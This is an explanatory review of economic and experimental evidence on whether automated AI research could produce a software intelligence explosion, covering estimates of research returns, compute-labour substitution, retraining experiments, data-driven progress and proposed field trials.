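Published papers are a questionable measure of research effort because the AI industry publishes less and less of its best work. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Staff grew 2.3-fold a year (a logarithmic rate of 0.85) and spending on compute grew 3.7-fold (1.3). The algorithmic efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year (1.1).

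To combine staff and compute into one measure of effort, they needed ε, the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, which they took from the share of research spending that goes to compute. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts the compute share at 59%. A fuller calculation, which leaves out non-research staff and includes pay in shares, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill took 0.67, the midpoint:

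r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

With compute fixed, the figure to compare with 1 is (1 − ε) × r, or about 0.32. Raising the compute share from 59% to 75% lowers r only from 0.99 to 0.93, but it lowers the fixed-compute figure from 0.40 to 0.23. Multiplying by (1 − ε) also lowers the paper-based estimate for language models, from 1.89 to about 0.6.

Both methods use estimates of training efficiency in language models, so the gap between 1.89 and 0.96 probably comes mainly from their different measures of effort. OpenAI's resources grew faster than the literature did, and faster growth in effort makes each unit of effort look less productive.

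### Rival rates of algorithmic progress

Threefold a year is at the low end of recent estimates and close to the result of a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which Tadepalli also uses. That study found that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The 95% interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to the two- to sixfold yearly range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites from a 2024 study. To study how a compute slowdown would affect time horizons, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from twofold to 37-fold.

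Higher estimates come from benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then split each model's capability, C, into a part due to training compute, F, and a part due to algorithms, b:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same. The estimate of k comes from comparing small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average slope was 0.168, and the intercept b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Dividing that rise by the slope gives the yearly drop in the log of the compute needed for a given capability, so the compute itself fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

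The result is very sensitive to the slope. Llama 2's slope of 0.20 implies fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 implies about twentyfold. A lower slope means that compute adds less capability, so algorithms must explain more of the observed gains, and the exponential magnifies the difference. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. When they followed the models with the best algorithms for their time, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold. Comparing models directly gave a median of about tenfold.

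The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2.7-fold figure covers pretraining and ends in 2023, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Benchmark scores also reflect fine-tuning and other later stages of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gain depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured, so even pretraining may have no single rate.

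Putting these rates into Ho and Whitfill's company calculation gives the following results. The last column shows how large c would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. At c = 1, doubling software efficiency adds as much research labour as doubling the AI workforce.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | r with compute fixed | c needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
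| 3.5-fold | 1.09 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 6-fold | 1.56 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.00 | 0.66 | 1.5 |

The higher rates are arguably the better match, because OpenAI's staff and compute go into every stage of development, and comparing them with pretraining progress alone understates r. But even tenfold progress leaves the loop below the threshold unless a better model is worth more to research than a proportional increase in the number of AI workers. With c at 1, efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year to cross the threshold.

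### What the measures miss

Measures of research effort based on papers or company budgets miss ideas that come from elsewhere. OpenAI builds on academic research, and academic resources have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including them would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r, perhaps by a lot. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year. If labour were the only input and efficiency tripled each year, r would be 1.3 with OpenAI's staff growth and 5.3 with the sector's. The true value is probably between these, but nobody knows where. Ho and Whitfill point out that many outside ideas may not work at the scale of frontier models, so counting them all equally may overstate their contribution.

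Uncertainty about training compute also weakens these estimates. Companies no longer disclose it for many of their leading models, so researchers have to guess. If the guess for a new model is a third of the true figure, its algorithms look three times as efficient as they are. Compute is also undercounted when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), because the small model's total leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, but other synthetic training data can cause a similar problem.

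The assumption of steady progress may also be wrong. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, frontier models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, though their detection method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. If efficiency growth is speeding up, the simple ratio understates r, the reverse of the error in chess. But the faster improvement could also come from an input that the measure of effort leaves out, such as compute spent on training models to reason.

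Fast progress can also increase research effort, because companies put more money and people into AI when it looks promising. To separate cause from effect, Erdil and colleagues looked for something that had changed research effort without affecting progress in any other way, but they didn't find a suitable candidate.

### Four companies and two opposite answers

The fixed-compute figures above assume that ε stays at two thirds however many AI workers share the same chips. That is true only if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, is exactly 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI companies. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

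They inferred σ from how companies respond to prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants to keep its costs down uses more compute per researcher. If the inputs replace each other easily, it shifts a long way. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, it hardly shifts at all. In the CES model, the relationship is

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of a line through the data is the estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu allowed each company its own constant, to absorb lasting differences between them.

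Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so a 1% rise in the price of labour relative to compute goes with about 2.6% more compute per worker. With a σ that high, compute would not hold back a software intelligence explosion.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments near frontier scale. The number a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute used in a frontier training run, which adds a term for training compute to the equation. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and frontier experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so more AI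 researchers would add nothing without more chips.

The two versions disagree because the price of an experiment depends on its size. A given amount of computation became much cheaper, but frontier training runs grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to the cost of a researcher. In both versions, companies spent a rising share of their research money on compute. This suggests that they were replacing labour with compute if compute was getting cheaper, or that they had to keep buying experiments anyway if experiments were getting more expensive.

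Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Variant | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
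| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, with one exception: under the alternative compute prices, the first version gives a σ of 0.89, which makes compute and labour complements. In the CES formula with equal weights, unlimited labour could then speed up research at most about 330-fold. That ceiling may be too high to matter much, but the result shows how much the estimate depends on which compute prices are used.

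The data also involve a lot of guesswork. Staff numbers include salespeople and managers, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest input is research compute. A press report put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. A commenter on an early version calculated that the method implies about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI over 2023 and 2024, when the company had spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. A constant undercount would not bias the first version, because the constant in the equation would absorb it, but an undercount that grew as compute became cheaper would bias it.

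The fixed ratio is a more serious problem for the second version. It makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. It also makes training compute, which they add as an explanatory variable, three times the research compute they are trying to explain. The equation can then fit the data very well with almost no contribution from prices, so an estimate near zero isn't surprising. Whitfill and Wu argue that adding training compute should not have changed the estimate if the raw-compute version were right, but with data built this way, it could have. Neither estimate should change anyone's view of compute bottlenecks much. The more useful finding is that the answer depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

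### Borrowing estimates from the rest of the economy

Before these estimates existed, researchers at Epoch AI relied on evidence from other industries. A study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. The researchers argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. In the CES formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited labour would speed up progress only about fivefold.

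In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that such estimates are only weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. They also tend to cover short periods. Estimates over longer periods are higher, possibly because firms have time to reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research within days or weeks.

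Davidson also infers σ from how large the maximum speed-up could plausibly be. Economic estimates imply that unlimited, maximally capable AI researchers would speed up software progress by between 2-fold and 100-fold. Davidson finds a limit below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, given how much such researchers could do with better-designed experiments, smaller test runs and more efficient code. A 30-fold limit corresponds to a σ of about 0.83, so Davidson prefers a range from about 0.83 to 1.

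Part of this argument is persuasive, since a manufacturing estimate cannot be trusted when extended across a thousandfold change in inputs. But the judgement about plausible ceilings comes from thinking through examples and talking to AI researchers, and the ceiling is nearly the point in dispute. There is also evidence from research itself. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research equipment and research labour in the United States from 1968 to 2019, using patent applications as the output. Its estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 implies a ceiling of about 5-fold to 16-fold with equal weights. Patents are a poor measure of ideas, and most of that research was very unlike machine learning, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the low estimates as peculiar to manufacturing.

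A sceptic can also argue that AI research needs experiments near frontier scale. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world's compute could support fell substantially over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently did not. This is evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against moderate values, because the research workforce grew rapidly over the same period and could have made up for some of the shortage.

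Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite bottlenecks. Davidson also suggests that compute probably wouldn't matter much until late in an explosion, since σ values of 0.83 and 1 give similar results early on. But the results already differ by a factor of about three when labour increases a thousandfold. With equal weights, the CES formula then gives a 10-fold speed-up at σ = 0.83 and a 32-fold speed-up at σ = 1.

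### Inputs that rise together

More years of the same kind of data would do little to settle these disagreements. Erdil and colleagues demonstrate the problem with US data from 1948 to 2014, when productivity and the number of researchers rose together with a correlation of 0.974. That correlation reduces the information available for separating their effects to 1 − 0.974², or about 5%, of what uncorrelated series would provide. The 67 yearly observations therefore provide about as much information as three uncorrelated ones. At the same correlation, it would take roughly 1,300 years of data to learn as much as from 67 uncorrelated years.

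The problem affects λ and β separately more than their ratio, so it still allows a reasonable estimate of r if the Jones law holds. But the American data barely support the law. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the measured number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The corresponding result for chess was stronger (p = 0.004), largely because the number of tests rose and fell while the engine kept improving.

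For AI companies, the same difficulty arises between labour and compute, where it affects the most important quantity. Ho and Whitfill's three growth rates fit any value of ε equally well. If ε were 0, r would be 1.29 and progress would accelerate with compute fixed, while if ε were 1, r would be 0.85 and extra labour would contribute nothing. Their estimate of 0.67 for ε comes entirely from the assumption that OpenAI divides its budget efficiently. A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work doubted that assumption and guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise output 1.5-fold, but doubling its chips only 1.18-fold. That guess implies an ε of about 0.3, which raises the fixed-compute figure from 0.32 to about 0.8.

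Another ten years of data from companies that buy more chips and hire more people at the same time would not rule out any of these values. Data from a company that suddenly lost access to chips but kept its staff would be more informative, as would randomised experiments that change one input and hold the other fixed.

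## Retraining experiments that trace where software progress came from

Retraining experiments avoid the problem of inputs that rise together. Researchers train one model with an innovation and one without it, keeping everything else the same, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text). If the model without the innovation needs twice as much compute, the innovation has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes shows whether the gain holds as models grow.

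### Putting the old parts back

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team started with a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It had 3.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), many thousands of times fewer than frontier models have. The team then replaced the model's modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed.

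| Modern component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each processing step (pre-norm) | Rescaling them afterwards (post-norm) | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters (an optimiser) | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
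| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling formula | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of the updates | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

Reverting any one of these changes less than doubles the compute needed. Multiplying the separate effects of reverting the activation function, position encoding, rescaling and schedule gives a 3.55-fold increase, but reverting all four together raised the compute needed only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works badly alongside newer ones, as a Model T engine would in a modern car, so reverting changes one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

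They also trained an LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and was the leading kind of language model before the Transformer arrived in 2017. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach the same loss. For innovations they couldn't easily test, they took factors from other studies: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. These four factors multiply to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

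### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of training compute, T:

loss = 1.9 + a × T^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α, which describes how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or about T^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as T^0.39, or by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in its compute.

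The fitted gap was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute of 2017 models gives 77-fold. For 2023 models, which used about 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps of training), the gap between LSTMs and early Transformers is 352-fold.

A second scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. An influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended growing models much faster than their training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found, with a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from published formulas, without training new models, as a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. All other changes together contribute a further factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, within a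 factor of 6.5 of the historical estimate. In logarithmic terms, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total.

The direction of the result is much more certain than its size, which depends on extrapolating the curves far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Anson Ho, notes that the Transformer runs stopped at around 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10^17, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the loss at 10^16 FLOP stays as measured, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better settings for the LSTM, which few people have tried to scale, could also narrow the gap.

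The study may also understate scale dependence, because it treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later estimates, one of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but in both the gain grows with compute.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, any single yearly rate of progress is ambiguous. Suppose developers use the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and only make it larger. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant relative to an ordinary Transformer that is half as efficient at every scale. The 63% reflects only the growth in compute, since the algorithm hasn't changed. Ho and colleagues' capability scale can't separate these cases, because it assumes that better algorithms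 raise capability equally at every amount of compute. They left testing that assumption to future work.

### Research on a fixed stock of chips

If algorithmic improvements help mainly in larger training runs, faster research on fixed compute yields less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade or so of algorithmic progress may have produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over ten years. Forethought used figures from an earlier version of their study to estimate progress with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of that gain would still have come from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

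A correction of that size would roughly halve any estimate of r that uses the faster rate. For example, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI would fall to about 0.5, before adjusting for scarce experimental compute.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the problem. Instead of treating gains in algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T, as interchangeable, they set:

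capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until T grows too. A fully automated laboratory could then produce much better algorithms that it has too few chips to exploit. It might not even recognise that they are better, since their advantage would only show up in runs too large for its chips.

The best reply is still that researchers favoured methods for large runs because they kept getting more chips, and would look for different methods if their supply were fixed. Some academic groups already concentrate on getting more out of small runs, and there is some evidence that this works. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Part of that drop came from running the same calculations faster,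 so the number of operations fell by less. Many people could also afford to work on this target, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment near frontier scale.

Forethought adds that scale dependence makes the past a less reliable guide, so progress could be faster or slower than past trends suggest. Each increase in compute may open up a new set of useful algorithms, and an explosion that began after a large compute build-out could start with a set that researchers had barely explored. If so, the 13-month figure is weak evidence about progress at 10^27 FLOP. This argument supports greater uncertainty, but it gives no reason to expect many useful algorithms among those still unexplored.

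In Epoch AI's review, Ho on balance considers an explosion less likely than before, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%. Ho thinks methods that give large gains at constant training compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them. But the review also estimates total software progress at about tenfold a year, which raises the estimated returns to research.

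### Old and new data with old and new models

Software progress includes better training data as well as better algorithms, and Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. The main example is Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Alibaba trained it on more text, including a great deal of synthetic material on mathematics, code and other subjects that benchmarks test. Millidge also cites the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, around $1 billion each, much of it apparently from AI developers.

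Millidge acknowledges that the argument for data as a source of progress comes from experience in the field and lacks detailed evidence. Epoch AI's review finds the argument plausible, especially where developers use distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from, using about 3% of that model's training compute. But studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress, so Ho isn't convinced that data explains all of it.

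As a direct test, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained a model for every combination. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

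At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest model recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains. But the gains overlap. Using the newest data and recipe together reduced the compute needed 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That may be true of scores, but the compute savings are clearly not independent.

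Their result is much higher than the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues allowed for data. The choice of measure must explain part of the difference, because a filter that selects educational text can raise scores on multiple-choice questions without doing much for prediction of ordinary web pages. For the same reason, better data may explain little of the 22,000-fold estimate, which is also based on loss. Scale probably matters too. The factor of 3 comes from models trained with 10 to 1,000 times as much compute, and small models have little capacity to spare for poor text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but became harmful with enough compute. Patel and Han expect something similar, since large models need so much text that strict filtering would mean repeating the remaining text dozens of times.

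The experiment also underestimates the contribution of work on models. Many innovations, such as those that keep training stable or save memory, matter because they make much larger runs possible, and a comparison at 10^19 FLOP captures almost none of their value. Patel and Han tuned little besides the learning rate (the size of each update), and they warn that the gains from model recipes are more uncertain than their error bars indicate. They tested neither synthetic data nor reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts. They think reinforcement learning has produced many of the gains of the past two years. The two-thirds share is therefore a good estimate for small models trained on public web text, but a weak one for frontier development.

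If better data accounts for a large share of software progress, that could make an explosion easier, because many data improvements seem easy to automate. An AI system can propose a data filter, train small models on the result and keep whatever works. Epoch AI's review raises the possibility that AI systems could sustain an explosion by building better environments for reinforcement learning, and this route might avoid the bottleneck in training compute.

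Data could also slow a takeoff. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same web scrape, and selecting from it again can bring only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues likewise regard better filtering of pretraining data as a one-time boost, though they think AI could help supply data for later stages of training. If developers instead have to keep buying examples from doctors, mathematicians and programmers, progress depends on a human input that grows slowly. Estimates of r that count only researchers and chips omit this input, so they overstate how much researchers and chips contribute. How far AI-generated data can replace human work is therefore the important unknown, and the crossing experiment didn't test it.

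### Whether small experiments predict large ones

All of these experiments use small models, and their results may not hold for large ones. AI developers also test most ideas on small models first, so the same uncertainty applies to a software-driven takeoff. According to Epoch AI's review, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

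The optimiser Muon is a well-studied example. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Its supporters claimed that it needs only half the compute of AdamW, the standard optimiser. *Muon* (2025), a paper that combines it with other design changes, puts the figure at 48–52%, with slightly larger savings in larger models.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller gains. It compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each one separately. Changing only the learning rate in a common AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, as large a speed-up as that claimed for many new optimisers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the speed-up from Muon and similar optimisers fell from at most 1.4-fold in the smallest models to about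 1.1-fold in the largest.

That decline may come partly from the choice of settings. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes consistent gains for this family of optimisers to carrying their settings over properly from small models to large ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Wen and colleagues, again found a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. But a variant that controls the size of the model's weights kept a gain of 20–30%, and that gain grew with longer training. The variant also beat AdamW in an 8-billion-parameter model, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

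*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that about 90% of the reported benefit of one modification to the Muon optimizer disappeared at small scale when standard Muon was tuned as carefully. The remaining benefit was real, and it rose from about 10% to 21% of the original gap as models grew eightfold. Unequal tuning would therefore have greatly overstated the gain, and testing only at one small size would have missed its growth.

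Developers of very large models have adopted Muon anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among them. So a method from a hobbyist-scale contest did reach the frontier, though adoption doesn't reveal how much compute it saves there. The answer also depends on what one measures:

- In image- and video-style models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a lower loss per training step at every size, but Muon's extra calculations cancelled some or all of the advantage in actual time.
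- Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that AdamW comes out ahead after fine-tuning if pretraining used enough data, and that larger models reach this point at a lower ratio of data to parameters.

To choose between two methods, a developer only needs small-scale tests that rank them correctly. Estimating progress also requires the size of the gain, which is much harder to extrapolate to larger models. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, the ranking held as models grew, but the gain shrank. Rankings can also change with model size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a family of simpler optimisers that could beat AdamW in small models when each update used enough text, but lost that advantage in a model with 720 million parameters.

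In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the most systematic study of transfer so far, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this trouble to poor tuning. They fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no regular relationship between size and loss. The relationship became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Smaller models were more sensitive to their settings, with only 7.9% of random settings coming close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

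Lourie and colleagues then applied the method to an old dispute about pre-norm and post-norm, the first row of the table above, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Experiments on models of at most 134 million parameters favoured pre-norm, the accepted answer, using about as much compute as a handful of runs at a billion parameters. This is encouraging, but they knew the answer in advance, and the final step took judgement. When they let each design have its own minimum loss, the curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win. Pre-norm stayed ahead only when they assumed the same minimum for both. The curves were reliable over about one order of magnitude in model size, but not beyond that.

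These findings bear directly on the study by Gundlach and colleagues, whose models fall in the size range where tuning matters most. They searched carefully over learning rates but left most other settings fixed. The two studies also disagree about pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues found that it scales better than post-norm, while Gundlach and colleagues treated it as part of a group of changes whose benefit hardly depends on scale. Their exponents for Transformers with and without those changes were 0.093 and 0.089. Even that small difference, if it held, would nearly double the gain from the changes as compute rises from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP.

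Lourie and colleagues apply their method only to changes in the model, with the data held fixed. When the data change, a lower loss no longer guarantees a more capable model, and they know of no equally reliable small-scale substitute for loss. Small experiments are therefore least dependable for studying data, which made the larger contribution in Patel and Han's comparison.

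## Experiments that vary researchers' compute and labour

Retraining experiments measure how much compute an innovation saves, but not how much labour and compute it took to find. To measure that, a company could randomly vary the size and compute budget of its research teams, then compare how much each team improves its software. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed randomising compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well, so that the two inputs would vary independently.

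Nobody appears to have run an experiment that varies the compute and labour of human research teams. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed field experiments inside frontier companies as future work. The closest study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), paid 24 human experts to design machine-learning experiments but gave them all the same compute budget.

### How the ideal trial would work

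The simplest design has four groups. One keeps its usual resources, one gets twice the researchers, one gets twice the compute, and one gets twice both. The company then multiplies the gain from doubling researchers by the gain from doubling compute, and compares the product with the joint gain from doubling both. For example, if σ (the elasticity of substitution) is 0.5 and the inputs have equal weights, doubling either one raises research output 1.33-fold. The product is 1.78, less than the twofold joint gain. In the CES model, the product is less than the joint gain whenever σ is below 1 and greater whenever σ is above 1, for any weights and even when crowding shrinks all the gains.

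The experimental unit has to be a team, because researchers share code and build on each other's results. Doubling a team's compute could mean giving it twice as many chips, or the same chips for twice as long. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that these are not interchangeable, because extra time allows more rounds of learning from results, while extra chips only allow more experiments in each round. For a software intelligence explosion, the relevant experiment varies the number of chips and keeps calendar time fixed. Teams also use AI agents now, so the company would have to ration inference compute in proportion to team size. Otherwise a team with more compute could increase its labour by running more agents.

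To measure the outcome, a separate group could retrain models with each team's best method and calculate the compute it saves. It would have to do this at several model sizes, including some too large for the teams to train with the compute they were given. If it tested only small models, teams with little compute would get full credit for methods that stop working at larger scales.

The trial would probably have to last months, because in a few weeks a team that loses most of its compute can do little except run fewer of its usual experiments. Chan and colleagues list slower ways to adapt to a shortage, such as better extrapolation from small experiments, approaches that rely less on compute, and algorithmic advances that need no experiments at all. A short trial would miss these and make compute look harder to replace than it is.

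Ideas would also leak between teams. If a team with extra compute finds a better optimiser and shares it, the other teams improve too, and the measured effect of compute shrinks. Isolating the teams would prevent this, but would also make them less productive by stopping them from sharing ideas. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much. It describes a system at Meta that enters AI agents in past Kaggle machine-learning contests and calculates where each result would have ranked among the human entrants. After 72 hours, eight agents that built on each other's solutions beat 76.0% of entrants on average. Eight that started from scratch each time beat 65.2%, hardly more than the 63.5% for a single agent that could build on its own work. The comparison overstates the value of sharing with others, because the isolated agents couldn't build on their own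 earlier attempts either, but isolation clearly affects performance. Randomising whole companies would avoid the problem, but there are far too few of them.

Luck is harder to deal with, because a few rare breakthroughs can account for most of the progress, as in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. Suppose 1% of teams make such a breakthrough during the trial, and doubling labour raises the chance to 1.4%. With 50 teams in each group, neither group would make a breakthrough in about 30% of such trials. The company could instead score steady progress on many smaller problems, but it would then learn little about breakthroughs. In *TasteVal*, none of the experts' final submissions contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of the 540 final AI submissions that the study classified.

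### Why doubling is not enough

Even without these problems, a trial that doubles labour would provide very little information about σ. The table below uses the CES formula with equal weights and fixed compute. Its last column uses an approximation from *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), a study of how much AI coding agents vary from run to run. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, each group needs about 16 × s²/d² members, where s is the standard deviation within a group. Here s is assumed to be 0.5 on a log scale, so a team one standard deviation above average produces about 1.65 times as much as an average one.

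| Labour multiplied by | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 | Teams per group to tell σ = 0.5 from σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 | about 1,150 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 | about 13 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 | about 2 |

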